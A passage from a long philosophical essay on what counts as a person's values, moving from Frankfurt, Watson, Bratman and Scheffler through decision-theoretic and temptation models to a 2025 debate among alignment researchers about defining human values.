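A second-order desire can be as fleeting as the craving it concerns. Judgements last longer, but they often don't settle how much weight to give each option. A young woman may judge that a life of research and a life in politics would both be worth living, and still have to decide how much each will count. The American philosopher Michael Bratman, in essays published from the 1990s on, argued that people settle such questions by adopting policies. A policy in his sense is a general intention, and the relevant policies here are intentions to treat certain of one's desires as reasons when deliberating.

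Someone with a policy against revenge may feel a strong desire to get even with a colleague. When he considers whether to support the colleague's promotion, he doesn't count the satisfaction of blocking it as a reason to block it. The desire may still sway him, but only by bypassing his deliberation. The woman on her diet might treat her craving the same way, weighing the cost of a donut and the company in the shop while refusing to count the craving itself.

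Bratman explains why such policies should represent where the agent stands. Intentions and plans connect what a person does this week with what she decided last year and expects to do next month. On a view of personal identity that goes back to John Locke, such connections help make her the same person over time. A policy therefore has an authority to represent her that a passing wish lacks, even if the wish is a higher-order desire.

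Bratman's and Lewis's accounts can differ on what the gambler values. On Lewis's account, this depends on what he desires to desire, so he could value stopping. On Bratman's account, he seems to value gambling, at least until he resolves to stop, because his life is organized around it and he probably has policies that give it weight. Bratman's account therefore gives less support than one might expect to the view that the gambler's faint wish to stop is what he values.

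If a man follows a policy of giving weight to his old school in his decisions, but is neither pleased when it thrives nor sorry when it closes, he hardly seems to value it. Samuel Scheffler's essay *Valuing* (2011) makes emotion part of the definition. To value something, he argues, is to believe it is good or worthy, to be susceptible to a range of emotions about it, to experience those emotions as merited, and to be disposed to treat considerations about it as reasons for action.

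A person who values a friendship will worry when the friend is ill, feel hurt when the friend forgets her, and think that these feelings make sense. Believing that friendship is good would not be enough, since someone can believe that bird-watching is a fine pursuit without valuing it herself. The woman on her diet might be disappointed to find the donut shop closed, but she wouldn't think the closure merited disappointment. She also doesn't believe that eating donuts is a good thing for her to do, so on Scheffler's account she doesn't value it.

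Scheffler thus reaches the narrow verdict about the donut without appealing to desires about desires. Like Watson, he allows for the effects of context. The emotions in question come and go with circumstances, but the susceptibility to them lasts.

Psychologists have gone further in separating values from situations. Shalom Schwartz's definition, the standard one in social psychology, is that values are desirable goals that vary in importance, serve as guiding principles in people's lives, and are "trans-situational". Honesty, for example, can matter at work, at home and among strangers. Schwartz uses this feature to distinguish values from attitudes and norms, which usually concern particular actions, objects or situations. In his survey, people rate how important each value on a list is as a guiding principle in their own lives.

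The pull of a nearby donut is not a value under this definition, and would not be even if the woman approved of it, because it is tied to a situation. But pleasure in general can be a value, and Schwartz includes hedonism among his ten basic values.

Schwartz's definition and Pope and Turner's premise that values vary with context can both describe the same woman, though they appear to conflict. Health is one of her goals both in the office and at the shop door, but its influence on her varies with what is on her mind. Schwartz uses the word "value" for the goal and also thinks that situations activate it, while Pope and Turner use the word for the influence.

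Psychologists also agree less than the term "standard definition" suggests. In *Values as Motives*, J. David Pincus (2024) complains that the study of values lacks theoretical consensus and proposes treating values as emotional needs. He also rejects the common view that values must be enduring, because he thinks indoctrination would otherwise be impossible. But indoctrination shows only that values can change over months or years. A recent convert to a cause may apply her new principles in every situation, which would make her values trans-situational in Schwartz's sense even though they are new.

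### Where endorsement gets its authority

Frankfurt's best reply to the regress is the condition of satisfaction he added. It requires the absence of an attitude rather than the presence of another one, so the regress can stop. But an aversion can be absent for bad reasons. A woman too exhausted or depressed to object to anything in herself would meet the condition, yet her exhaustion would hardly make the desire more her own.

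Watson defends his account by pointing out that nobody can step back from all their evaluations at once. A person can reject some of her principles only from the standpoint of other principles she holds, and if she rejected them all she would have no standpoint left. Adrian Piper argues in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* that this doesn't free Watson from the regress. He identifies values with ends that define a "defensible" life, but calling ends defensible doesn't make them so. Without an account of what makes a life good, and to whom it must be defensible, howling at the moon could qualify as such an end if it were someone's favourite activity.

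Piper and Watson seem to want different kinds of authority. Piper asks what would justify a person's ends, and Watson has no general answer. But to decide what someone values, it may be enough to know which ends are his own. If a man calmly and sincerely placed howling at the moon at the centre of a good life, his values would be strange but still his. If we accept this reply, however, "defensible" can mean only that he is willing to defend his values.

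Watson raises a related difficulty in his introduction to *Free Will*. He observes that the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state has conditioned from infancy, might have perfectly effective second-order volitions. He concedes in a note that the point applies equally to his own theory. It also applies to the later theories, because conditioning could give a person policies, feelings that seem merited, or a goal that she applies everywhere.

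A defender of the narrow definition could add a requirement about how the endorsement came about, or ask what the person would endorse if she understood how her endorsement arose. Either addition seems reasonable, but then present endorsement is no longer enough to make something a value.

The regress objection in its original form is strongest against Frankfurt and Lewis, who rely on desires about other desires. Bratman can partly answer it by appealing to the role that policies play over time. The objection does not apply to Scheffler and Schwartz, because neither bases a value's standing on a hierarchy of desires.

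### Embracing what one judges not worth doing

Watson later admitted a different fault in his theory, in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987): it conflated valuing a thing with judging it good. A person can judge something valuable and not care about it. She can also wholeheartedly do something she doesn't judge best, because it is fun or thrilling, and have no misgivings. She need not think it fits any general view of life she would be prepared to defend.

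Suppose the woman stops outside the shop, thinks that on the whole she shouldn't, and goes in laughing. She enjoys the donut and has no regrets that evening. She has acted against her considered judgement just as the unwilling addict has, though it would be odd to compare her with him, since she isn't fighting anything.

Watson's 1975 theory already contains a reply, since it allows that a person may value what she desires and yet desire it more strongly than she values it. On this reading, the woman places some value on pleasure, ranks it below her health, and shows ordinary weakness of will. The reply works for many cases, but less well if she doesn't regard the episode as a weakness and would happily do it again while judging it the same way. We can't tell from how she ranks her options which of them she is wholeheartedly behind.

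This objection hurts only the accounts that make a judgement of worth essential, including Watson's original theory and, to a lesser extent, Scheffler's, which requires a belief that the thing is good but not that it is best. Frankfurt and Lewis can say that the woman is glad to be moved by her desire, and so values what she is doing. Schwartz has no difficulty either, because a taste for thrills falls under stimulation, another of his ten values. For Bratman, the answer depends on whether she has a policy of giving weight to fun. If she acted on a whim, his account barely applies to her.

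### Acting on a concern one disowns

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner, and as they near free territory his conscience torments him. He sets off in the canoe to give Jim up, but when two armed men stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he finds he can't do it. He says the man is white and lets them suspect there is smallpox aboard. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

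In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly argues that something better than squeamishness stopped Huck from turning Jim in. During their days together, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, although he couldn't have put it that way. He protects Jim because of Jim's humanity, which is an excellent reason, even though he believes he is doing wrong. Arpaly concludes that Huck deserves moral credit.

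Huck regards his concern for Jim much as the unwilling addict regards his craving. He wishes it hadn't moved him, and he judges what it led him to do wrong. If we go by what he endorses, he values the property rights of Jim's owner and doesn't value Jim's freedom. Most readers would say the episode shows the reverse.

Huck's conscience differs from the aversion to divorce that Watson traces to upbringing. The man in Watson's example no longer sees any justification for his aversion, whereas Huck accepts the justification he was taught, and when he thinks the matter over he reaches the conclusion his town would have reached. Watson's example therefore doesn't show that Huck's conscience is only a habit his town drilled into him.

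A more promising reply appeals to what Huck would endorse on better reflection. If he understood that nobody can own Jim, he would endorse his concern, so it was one of his values all along. Lewis's talk of ideal conditions suggests a reply of this kind. The reply gives the right answer about Huck, but only after we correct one of his deepest moral beliefs, and we chose which belief to correct because we already knew which of his attitudes was admirable. If we instead corrected the dieting woman's foolish ideal of thinness, we might show that she really values donuts.

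One can also accept all of Arpaly's conclusions and deny that they concern values, because her argument is about who deserves praise. Huck's care for Jim does him credit, and we may still reserve the word "value" for what a person endorses. This position is consistent, but it weakens the case for the narrow definition. The gambler's wish was supposed to count as a value because it represents him better than his craving does, yet Huck's disowned concern seems to represent him better than his principles do.

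No version based on actual endorsement avoids this problem. Scheffler's comes closest, because Huck has many of the emotions that go with valuing Jim and acts on considerations about Jim's safety. But he does not believe that helping Jim escape is good, or feel that his reluctance to betray Jim is merited. Scheffler could say that Huck values Jim as a friend without valuing Jim's freedom. That is partly true, but it leaves out the part of Huck's conduct for which Arpaly thinks he deserves credit.

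### Caring without reflecting

Frankfurt counts all very young children and all non-human animals with desires as wantons. Watson says that animals, as we normally think of them, have appetites and perhaps passions but no system of evaluations. Yet a toddler who brings her blanket to a crying brother seems to care about him, as dogs seem to care about their owners. If caring is a way of valuing, then valuing can't require endorsement.

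Animals pose a problem even for the claim that desiring something involves seeing it as good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that rats appear to want to escape from cats and to be near other rats, though they seem unlikely to represent anything as good. If rats can desire things without seeing them as good, it is hard to see why people couldn't. The narrow definition is less vulnerable to this objection than theories on which every desire involves seeing something as good, because its defenders can accept that rats have desires and deny only that they have values.

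They can say the same about the toddler by distinguishing caring from valuing. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska has argued that young children can care about things in a way that is fully their own without reflecting on their desires. Someone who accepts this can say that the toddler cares about her brother and will come to value him once she can think about what matters to her. The distinction is reasonable, but anyone who draws it this way concedes that an attitude can be a person's own without her endorsement, even though Frankfurt introduced second-order volitions to explain how a desire can be a person's own.

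The concession affects every version of the narrow definition, since a two-year-old has no policies, guiding principles or desires about her desires. It is less damaging than Huck's case, because Huck can reflect and seems to reach the wrong answer, whereas the toddler has not yet reflected at all. The broad definition easily counts her concern for her brother as a value, but it also counts her urge to grab his biscuit.

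## The definition in decision theory: values as stable utilities

A toddler who brings her crying brother a blanket also wants his biscuit, and what she does next depends on whether comforting him or having the biscuit matters more to her. A list of the pulls on her, or of the commitments she endorses, doesn't show how much of one thing she would give up for another. Decision theorists start with these trade-offs and represent them with a utility function. Alignment researchers have largely followed them. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the dominant approach in both the theory and practice of alignment defines human values as preferences, sometimes called "reward" or "utility".

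### What the numbers stand for

A utility function can represent someone's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, for example, preferring salad to toast and toast to a donut means she also prefers salad to a donut. When there are finitely many options, these two conditions are enough to guarantee a utility function whose numbers show only how she ranks the options.

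To make the gaps between the numbers meaningful too, decision theorists ask about gambles. Suppose the woman on her diet is indifferent between toast for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of salad and a one-third chance of a donut. If we score the donut 2 and the salad 5, toast must score 4, because that is the gamble's average score.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the theorem behind this method, which adds two conditions on preferences between gambles. By continuity, a high enough chance of salad makes the gamble better than toast, and a low enough chance makes it worse. By independence, if she prefers salad to toast, she also prefers a ticket that might win her salad to one that might win her toast, provided the tickets are otherwise identical. Anyone who meets all four conditions acts as if she were choosing the act *a* with the highest expected utility:

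EU(a) = Σ Cr(s)·U(s_a)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world. Cr(s) is her confidence that *s* is the actual state, and U(s_a) is the utility of the outcome *a* would have in *s*.

The words "as if" leave open what in her mind, if anything, corresponds to these numbers. Revealed preference theory doesn't require anything to. On this theory, to prefer salad to a donut is just to choose it, or to be disposed to choose it, when both are available. Anything that makes choices, including a committee or a language model, can therefore have preferences, whether or not it has a mind.

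Daniel Hausman, an American philosopher of economics, thinks that economists' own practice commits them to more than this. He takes a preference to be a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks options, and subjective because it ranks them as the person understands them. The woman's rankings of foods by taste and by healthiness are both only partial evaluations. Her total evaluation reflects everything she finds relevant, though it may still be hasty or rest on a whim. If we know it, along with her beliefs and the options open to her, we know what she will do.

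Hausman objects to revealed preference theory because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If the woman walks past the shop because she wrongly thinks it has closed, her choice doesn't show that she would rather go without a donut. Johanna Thoma, who defends a version of the theory, would describe the options as the woman sees them, and a donut wasn't one of them. But then we can't tell what she chose just by watching her. People also have preferences about things they can't choose, such as who wins an election. Thoma allows for this by counting hypothetical choices as well as actual ones. Hausman answers that a disposition to choose something if one believed it was available is already a state of mind. He seems right about people, though he accepts that committees, animals and robots may have preferences in a sense that doesn't require such states.

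Erik Angner replies in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that preferences in economics don't need an explicit definition of the kind Hausman wants. That may be true for economists, who can judge a model by its predictions. It is less helpful to someone who defines values as preferences, because their account of values depends on what "preference" means.

The donut is an awkward case for Hausman's account, on which the woman can't choose what she ranks lower. If she knows she could go home but enters the shop, her total evaluation at that moment must put the donut first, since it includes every influence on her choice apart from her beliefs and constraints. Hausman regards this as an idealization that works well enough when someone is buying a car. He grants that the standard model is uninformative when we are interested in how desire, intention and self-command interact, as we are with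 the donut.

### Values as rates of exchange

Winsberg argues in *Managing Values in Science* (2024) that philosophers should nonetheless identify values with the utilities of decision theory, meaning numerically weighted preferences over outcomes. He is writing about the values that influence scientists, as Elliott and Korf were when they distinguished four concepts of a value.

His main reason is that values have to be comparative to guide a decision. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that we should demand better evidence that a drug is free of toxins than that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a mistake about the drug would be worse. Winsberg adds that we can't know how much better the evidence should be unless we know how much worse it is to be poisoned than to have a faulty buckle. Similarly, scientists who disagreed about COVID-19 models all thought it valuable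 to avoid disease, but disagreed about how valuable it was compared with avoiding other harms, such as lost schooling.

The friend who does the woman's shopping has the same problem. He knows that she cares about her health and loves donuts, but that doesn't tell him whether to buy her one on her birthday. He also needs to know the rate at which she would trade health for pleasure. This need is the best argument for the decision theorist's definition. A list of the ends she endorses doesn't include any rates, and the strength of her craving at five o'clock is a poor guide to the rate she would want him to use.

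Winsberg doesn't think people must have these rates in their heads. On the view he calls "logicist", which he associates with Frank Ramsey, values are what a theorist has to posit to understand someone's decisions as rational. How much a person values A relative to B just is how she is disposed to choose when forced, for instance between one A and two Bs. Unlike strict revealed preference theorists, he denies that we can infer her values from her choices alone, because her choices also depend on her beliefs and her attitude to risk. Someone may pick the Rice Krispies only because she thinks she saw a spider in the Corn Flakes. He doubts that even the chooser can fully separate her values from her beliefs.

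But what the woman would choose changes during the day. At breakfast she might refuse to order a donut for the evening at any price, and at the shop door she might pay $4 for one. Winsberg holds that the right decision problem will always elicit a person's single set of values. It is hard to see why either the breakfast problem or the shop-door problem would be the right one for her.

Walasek and Brown (2023) deny that people compare things on a universal scale. They propose that people compare options only by specific "covering values", which may reflect their goals, motivations or current states. The woman might compare foods by healthiness in the morning and by taste when she is hungry, with no fixed rate between the two. Winsberg could answer that she still chooses when forced to, and that her choice implies a rate. But her choices would imply one rate at breakfast and another at the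 door, so he needs a further reason to think her values stay the same.

He also recognizes that people buy many cheap things out of habit, such as the laundry detergent their parents used. A donut is hardly more important than detergent. But he argues that scientists who follow a convention could always have departed from it, so following it reflects their values too. By the same reasoning, the woman's habitual donut reflects hers. His account therefore includes almost as much among her values as the broad definition does, though it combines everything into one set of weights.

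### Do bids differ from grades?

Pope and Turner reject this definition. They argue that values bid for options and vary with context, whereas a utility function grades options and is constant. They give no formula for bidding, so the one below is a reconstruction for testing these two claims, and their essay does not commit them to it.

Suppose that several influences act on a person. In context *c*, influence *i* is active to the degree a_i(c), and it pushes for option *o* with strength b_i(o). The total bid for the option is then

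B(o,c) = Σ a_i(c)·b_i(o)

Suppose the woman has just two influences, one for health and one for sugar. The health influence pushes for going home with strength 3, the sugar influence pushes for the donut with strength 4, and neither pushes for the other option. At breakfast, the activity level is 1 for health and 0.2 for sugar, so the totals are 3 for going home and 0.8 for the donut. At the shop door, the activity level is 0.8 for health and 1 for sugar, so the totals are 2.4 for going home and 4 for the donut.

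At the shop door, B assigns a number to each option and chooses the option with the higher number. A utility function can be used in the same way, so bids and grades are much the same within a single context.

Economists often use models in which people don't always take the option with the highest utility, and higher utility only raises the probability of a choice. Utilities in these models are like bids, which also only make an option more likely. In the logit model, the odds of choosing one option over another depend on the difference between their utilities. If we put the woman's totals into the simplest form of this model, she chooses the donut about 83% of the time at the shop door and about 10% of the time at breakfast.

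The first of two remaining differences is that the tug also brings the donut to mind, which neither B nor a utility function does. Economists who want to allow for overlooked options add a separate account of which options people notice. For Pope and Turner, the same influence both suggests the donut and favours it, which is a substantive psychological claim that the formula leaves out.

The other difference is that Pope and Turner's values correspond to the separate terms of the sum, while a utility function corresponds to the total. Hausman draws a similar distinction between partial and total evaluations. The sugar influence alone doesn't determine what the woman does, so Pope and Turner are right that a value, in their sense, is not a utility function. But a decision theorist could accept this and use "values" for the considerations that contribute to the total and "utility" for the total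 itself, so the premise about bidding is no reason for decision theorists to stop using utility functions.

### Writing the context into the outcome

The premise about constancy looks stronger, because the woman's ranking reverses between breakfast and the shop door. A decision theorist can reply that a donut at the shop door and a donut at breakfast are different outcomes, with scores of 4 and 0.8. B is then a single function that stays the same throughout the day.

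Hausman thinks that preferences can hold across contexts only if they are between complete states of the world. For example, whether a man prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much he has eaten, whether he is on a diet, and whether the ice cream might drip on his suit. Hausman calls a ranking of complete states an idealization, since nobody could rank so many states.

However, if we can divide outcomes as finely as we like, a utility function will fit almost any behaviour. Bales describes an agent who trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. The agent seems to have intransitive preferences, but if "a banana at time 1" and "a banana at time 2" are different outcomes, we can find utilities that make all three trades sensible. We could even assign a positive utility to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything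 else. So we learn nothing from the fact that someone acts as if she had a utility function, unless we restrict what the function can depend on.

The philosopher John Broome suggested that we treat two outcomes as different only if it would be reasonable to prefer one to the other. It is reasonable to care whether one is hungry when one eats, but not whether one has passed an odd number of lamp posts. The smell from the shop is less clear. If it gives the woman a reason to want a donut, her preferences may have been stable all along, but if it merely sets off a craving, they have changed. To decide, we need to know which influences on her are reasons, and this is close to the question that defenders of the narrow definition are trying to answer.

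Shard theorists face a similar problem. If we can choose the activation levels after seeing what someone does, B will fit her behaviour whatever it is. Their theory of learning does restrict the levels, since it predicts that sugar will have more pull in situations like those where it rewarded her before. That prediction could turn out to be false. But a decision theorist could restrict how utility depends on context in the same way and make the same predictions. Variation with context therefore doesn't show that a utility function is the wrong way to represent what moves her.

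Even with finer outcomes, we can't learn from the woman's choices within each context how she compares one context with another. At the shop door she chooses between going in and going home, not between a donut at the door and a donut at breakfast. If we added 10 to both totals at the door, we would predict the same choice.

She does compare them when she crosses the road to avoid the shop. If the totals were her utilities, we would expect her to prefer the shop door, where her best option scores 4, to breakfast, where it scores 3, and to seek out the smell of donuts. Shard theorists can explain why she avoids it: the health influence is already active further down the street and pulls her toward crossing. A decision theorist can represent this too, but only by adding information about which contexts she prefers to be in.

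### The case for constancy

Decision theorists also argue that preferences should be constant, because people whose preferences shift can lose money for nothing. Suppose the woman is carrying some fruit, and near the shop she pays $1 to swap it for a donut. At home, after the craving has passed, she pays $1 to swap the donut for the same kind of fruit. She now has what she started with but is $2 poorer. If she did this 250 working days a year, she would lose $500 a year. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

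The example works only if she doesn't eat the donut. If she ate it on the way home, she would have paid $1 for something she wanted at the time and would have nothing to swap back. She can also avoid the loss by thinking ahead. If she realizes near the shop that she will want to swap again at home, she can see that her choice is between keeping her fruit and having fruit with $2 less. A craving may keep her from reasoning this way, but then the loss comes partly from failing to plan and not only from her changing preferences.

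Some writers on AI use money pumps to argue that highly capable systems will act as if they maximized expected utility, because otherwise others could exploit them. Bales replies that being exploitable does not harm an agent unless someone exploits it. An exploiter would have to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and be in a position to offer the trades.

Bales notes that ordinary events, without an exploiter, could also lead an agent through a series of choices that leaves it worse off. For the donut trades, a shop on the way home and fruit for sale near the woman's flat might be enough. But he points out that this justifies protection only against losses that are likely to arise this way. The woman could refuse to swap food twice in one evening while her other preferences went on changing with her circumstances.

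Complete protection also has drawbacks. The effort of making preferences consistent could have gone into something else. Explicitly maximizing expected utility is also computationally intractable if one distinguishes states of the world finely enough, and the decision theorist needed fine distinctions to make the woman's preferences constant. Bales adds that an AI system with cyclic preferences might not want to build a successor with acyclic ones, because the successor would lack one of the original system's preferences and might pay for things that the original doesn't want. Similarly, to have the same ranking in every context, the woman would have to give up either her diet or her liking for a donut when she is hungry.

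He also observes that company boards often decide by majority vote, even though majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Such boards survive in competitive markets, perhaps because people rarely exploit them or because voting has other benefits. Bales thinks the threat of exploitation may still push AI systems towards consistency, especially in situations they often encounter. That is a reason to expect the woman to stop losing $2 a trip, but not to expect her preferences to be constant everywhere.

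The money pump argument also doesn't establish what a value is, because it is about how people should choose. Even if it shows that the woman would be better off with constant preferences, the changing influences she has now could still be values, just as a harmful false belief is still a belief. Pope and Turner could accept the argument and keep their definition. It would count against them only if we agreed with Winsberg that values are whatever we must posit to understand someone's decisions as rational, because consistency would then be part of what makes something a value.

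### Three models of temptation

Economists and philosophers have built models for people like the woman outside the shop, and these models differ over which part of her psychology stays constant. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published one of the best known in 2001. In their model, a person first chooses a menu, meaning a set of options, and then chooses something from it. The utility of menu A is

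U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where *x* and *y* range over the items on the menu. The function *u* measures how good an item is when there is no alternative to tempt her, and *v* measures how tempting it is. Suppose that salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and the donut has u = 2 and v = 2.

| Menu | What she eats | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 5 − 0 | 5 |
| Salad and donut | Salad | 5 − 2 | 3 |
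| Donut only | Donut | 4 − 2 | 2 |

If both are on the menu, she eats the salad, because its total of u + v is 5 and the donut's is 4. But the menu is worth only 3 to her, because resisting the donut takes away 2. She would therefore avoid the shop even if she were certain to resist. If the donut's temptation rose from 2 to 4, its total would be 6 and she would eat it. The menu would then be worth 2 to her, the same as a menu with only the donut.

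The sum *u* + *v* works like a bid that combines two influences, *u* and *v*. The subtraction supplies the information about contexts that the bids lacked. Temptation counts in favour of choosing the donut once it is on the menu, but against menus that include the donut. So one constant utility function can represent a woman who feels a pull, dislikes having to resist it, and plans her walk accordingly. The basic model keeps the strength of temptation constant, though, so we would have to add something to represent the effect of a missed lunch.

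In this model, the natural candidate for what she values is *u*, which gives her ranking of foods when she can commit herself in advance, while *v* represents the tug. But a person may not always endorse *u*. A man might cross the road to avoid a homeless person because he knows that, face to face, he would give away $10. He prefers a menu without the option of giving, so in the model generosity is his temptation. We can't tell from his crossing whether he is protecting his savings from an impulse he disapproves of or avoiding a demand that he thinks is justified.

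Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel modeled addiction differently in 2004. A person in a "cold" mode chooses according to her preferences and takes future risks into account. Environmental cues can put her into a "hot" mode, in which she takes the drug regardless of her preferences. Past use makes her more sensitive to these cues. Bernheim and Rangel treat what she does in the hot mode as a mistake, so they don't count it as evidence of her preferences.

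To apply the model to the woman, suppose that going home to a salad is still worth 5 to her and eating a donut is worth 2. The smell has a 40% chance of triggering the hot mode if she passes the shop and a 5% chance if she takes another street, but the extra walking lowers her utility by 0.5. Passing the shop has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8. Taking the other street has an expected utility of 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.5 = 4.35, so she takes it.

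Both models explain the detour, but only Gul and Pesendorfer's can explain it for a woman who is certain to resist. She may still take the longer route to avoid the effort of resisting, whereas in Bernheim and Rangel's model she has no reason to take it, because she risks no mistake.

On Bernheim and Rangel's view, her values are the preferences she acts on in the cold mode, and the tug is a malfunction. This agrees with the narrow definition about the donut, but it depends on how the choice came about rather than on whether she approves of the desire. They supported their model with evidence that addictive drugs disrupt the way the brain forecasts pleasure. We would need similar evidence about donuts before calling the purchase a mistake. Otherwise we would just be preferring her breakfast judgement to her evening one. Abandoning a plan when something triggers a strong feeling, and regretting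 it later, isn't enough to show a malfunction. Huck Finn does the same when he fails to give Jim up, and few readers would call that a malfunction.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List take a third approach, in which context determines which properties of the options, such as being sweet or healthy, motivate a person. A fixed weighing relation ranks combinations of these motivating properties. The woman prefers the option whose motivating properties rank higher.

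Suppose only healthiness is salient at breakfast, so she prefers the salad. At the shop door, sweetness also becomes salient. If her weighing relation ranks sweetness above healthiness, she now prefers the donut. Her preference has changed even though her weighing relation is the same.

Another possible explanation of the same choices is that her weighing relation ranks healthiness above sweetness, but only sweetness is salient at the shop door because she has forgotten about her health. A notice about diabetes on the door would help to distinguish these explanations. She should go home after reading it if she had forgotten about her health, but it should make no difference if healthiness was already salient to her.

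The model also implies that making a property salient can't change how she ranks two options if neither has it. We still need independent evidence about what is salient to her, or we could explain any choice by saying that the right property had come to mind.

The weighing relation stays constant here, so a decision theorist would probably identify it with her values. Pope and Turner might instead point to the salient properties, which vary with context and directly affect what she does. The model includes both, which suggests that one can accept the facts behind the premise about constancy without choosing between the two definitions. But she might not endorse a relation just because it is constant. In the first explanation, it ranks sweetness above healthiness, and she keeps to her diet only when sweetness isn't on her mind.

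### How a person divides her options

These models all start from a given division of the possibilities, such as salad or donut. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that how people divide the possibilities is part of what they value. If so, we can't first list someone's options and then add their values as a separate set of weights.

In Aronowitz's main example, Masha grew up keeping Jewish religious law and has since become an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", which can lead her to choose a different meal than if she had asked "spicy or not?" Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values some aspects of her old life, though she also values her secular one.

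The obvious reply is that the division only reflects values Masha has or used to have. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. If an engineer gives a maze-solving program a goal and then works out which features of the maze it must represent, the division follows from the goal. But people's divisions have other sources. In one experiment she discusses, participants watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, apparently because French tends to use a new verb there.

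Personal history can also affect how people divide things up, and revising every division whenever their aims changed would take a lot of effort. Aronowitz argues that people's divisions therefore contain information about what matters to them that we couldn't infer from their current explicit aims. Since the divisions also affect what people do, she thinks it is better to count them as part of valuing than as a mere trace of it. She admits she knows of no experiment that directly tests whether people's past values persist in this way, so Masha's case rests on more general findings about memory.

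Her argument applies to the donut. Someone who leaves work asking "donut or no donut?" has to decide about donuts every evening. If she asked "which way shall I walk?", she might not think of donuts. She could assign each outcome the same utility in both cases and still eat more donuts in the first.

A decision theorist could say that this shows a fault in her reasoning rather than a difference in her values. Aronowitz discusses a similar case, in which Hamza cares about birds but chooses between single-pane and double-pane windows without considering which coatings are safest for them. On the usual view, he values birds fully but has framed his decision badly. Aronowitz thinks he is ambivalent about birds if he does this consistently. Her description is plausible if he keeps ignoring them after people remind him, but if one reminder would make him change his order, the usual view seems better.

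Aronowitz limits her conclusion to agents with limited powers of thought. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the desirability of an act doesn't depend on how we divide the possibilities, so an ideal agent's values could be separate from its way of dividing them. Real people can't consider every possibility, and what they leave out affects what they do. Her view is also hard to combine with the narrow definition, because Masha has rejected the rule about meat and dairy and presumably wouldn't endorse letting it shape her lunch.

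## Whether an itch is a value: a dispute among alignment researchers

A decision theorist can assign a small utility to scratching an itchy nose without asking whether people value it. Alignment researchers argued over that question in 2025. The argument began when John Wentworth published the post *What Is the Alignment Problem?*, which tries to explain what "human values" refers to. A commenter objected that Wentworth had defined desires instead. The commenter can be identified as Steven Byrnes because he cites his own series of posts on valence, a number he thinks the brain assigns to each thought. A third person then disputed one of Byrnes's examples, a man who stays in bed after his alarm.

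### Values as the source of rewards

Wentworth worked out his definition with David Lorell. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), they start from how people talk about having been wrong about what they want. Someone tries something she thought she wanted and finds it dull, or decides that a goal she chased for years was only a social script. She would say she had misjudged what she wanted, not that one urge had replaced another. Wentworth and Lorell infer that people have beliefs about their own values, and that these beliefs can be mistaken and can improve with evidence.

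They propose that the evidence is reward, meaning inner signals such as the pleasure of a taste. In their example, a man eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys them, and comes to think they are good. Then he learns that they are ant larvae, pictures them squirming and feels disgust, which lowers his estimate of how good they are. When somebody tells him they are healthy, his estimate rises again, even though the news gives him no pleasure, because he already believes that health is valuable. Later he reflects that he has an inborn aversion to putting insects in his mouth and would have felt disgust whatever his values were. The disgust is therefore weak evidence about them, and he reverses part of the drop it caused.

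In the discussion of *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, a reader named Johannes raised a harder case. He imagined a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts someone, but who disapproves of hurting people and avoids it. Johannes suggested that hurting people might still be one of the sadist's values, which he trades off against others. A defender of the post replied that there need not be a trade-off. The sadist can attribute the pleasure to an inborn response, which gives him less reason to think that he values hurting people, an inference statisticians call explaining away.

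Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the sadist starts out 20% confident that he values other people's pain and 10% confident that he has an inborn sadistic response. Suppose also that the two are independent, that either would certainly make hurting people feel good, and that nothing else would. The chance of the good feeling is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Once he has felt it, he should become 0.2/0.28, or about 71%, confident that he values other people's pain. If he then becomes certain that he has the inborn response, that confidence should fall back to 20%. Explaining the pleasure away cancels the evidence that he values other people's pain, but it provides no evidence that he doesn't. He would need something else for that, such as the remorse he feels afterwards.

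The method also requires a way to tell inborn responses from values, which is difficult if, as Byrnes argues in *Valence & Normativity* (2023), all motivation has inborn roots. On his account, a wish for the oppressed to get justice comes mainly from inborn social drives, just as a wish to sit down comes from an inborn drive to save energy. If so, the man's pleasure in the taste of escamoles has the same kind of origin as his disgust. Wentworth and Lorell treat the pleasure as evidence of value and the disgust as interference. They need a reason for this distinction that wouldn't also class a mother's love for her child as interference.

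In the 2025 post, Wentworth supports the account with three facts that he finds hard to reconcile. Rewards seem to train people's values. Yet most people avoid and disapprove of heroin, however rewarding it would be. People also value things, such as sports cars, that did not exist when the human brain evolved. He knows of only one type of model that fits all three facts, which Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt named Value Reinforcement Learning. In his version, the brain looks for a compact explanation of its rewards. If it keeps getting rewards around sports cars, and the values it has already assigned to other things don't explain them, it assigns a value to sports cars. Because the brain can also attribute a reward to some other cause, a person can expect heroin to feel wonderful and still think it worthless.

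Shard theorists have another explanation of why people avoid heroin. Pope and Turner's juice-lover turns down the wire because of his juice-shard, without inferring anything about what he values. Wentworth doesn't think such explanations threaten his own. He points out that a gas still has a temperature even though physicists can describe it molecule by molecule. Shards could likewise explain behaviour in detail while values exist at a higher level.

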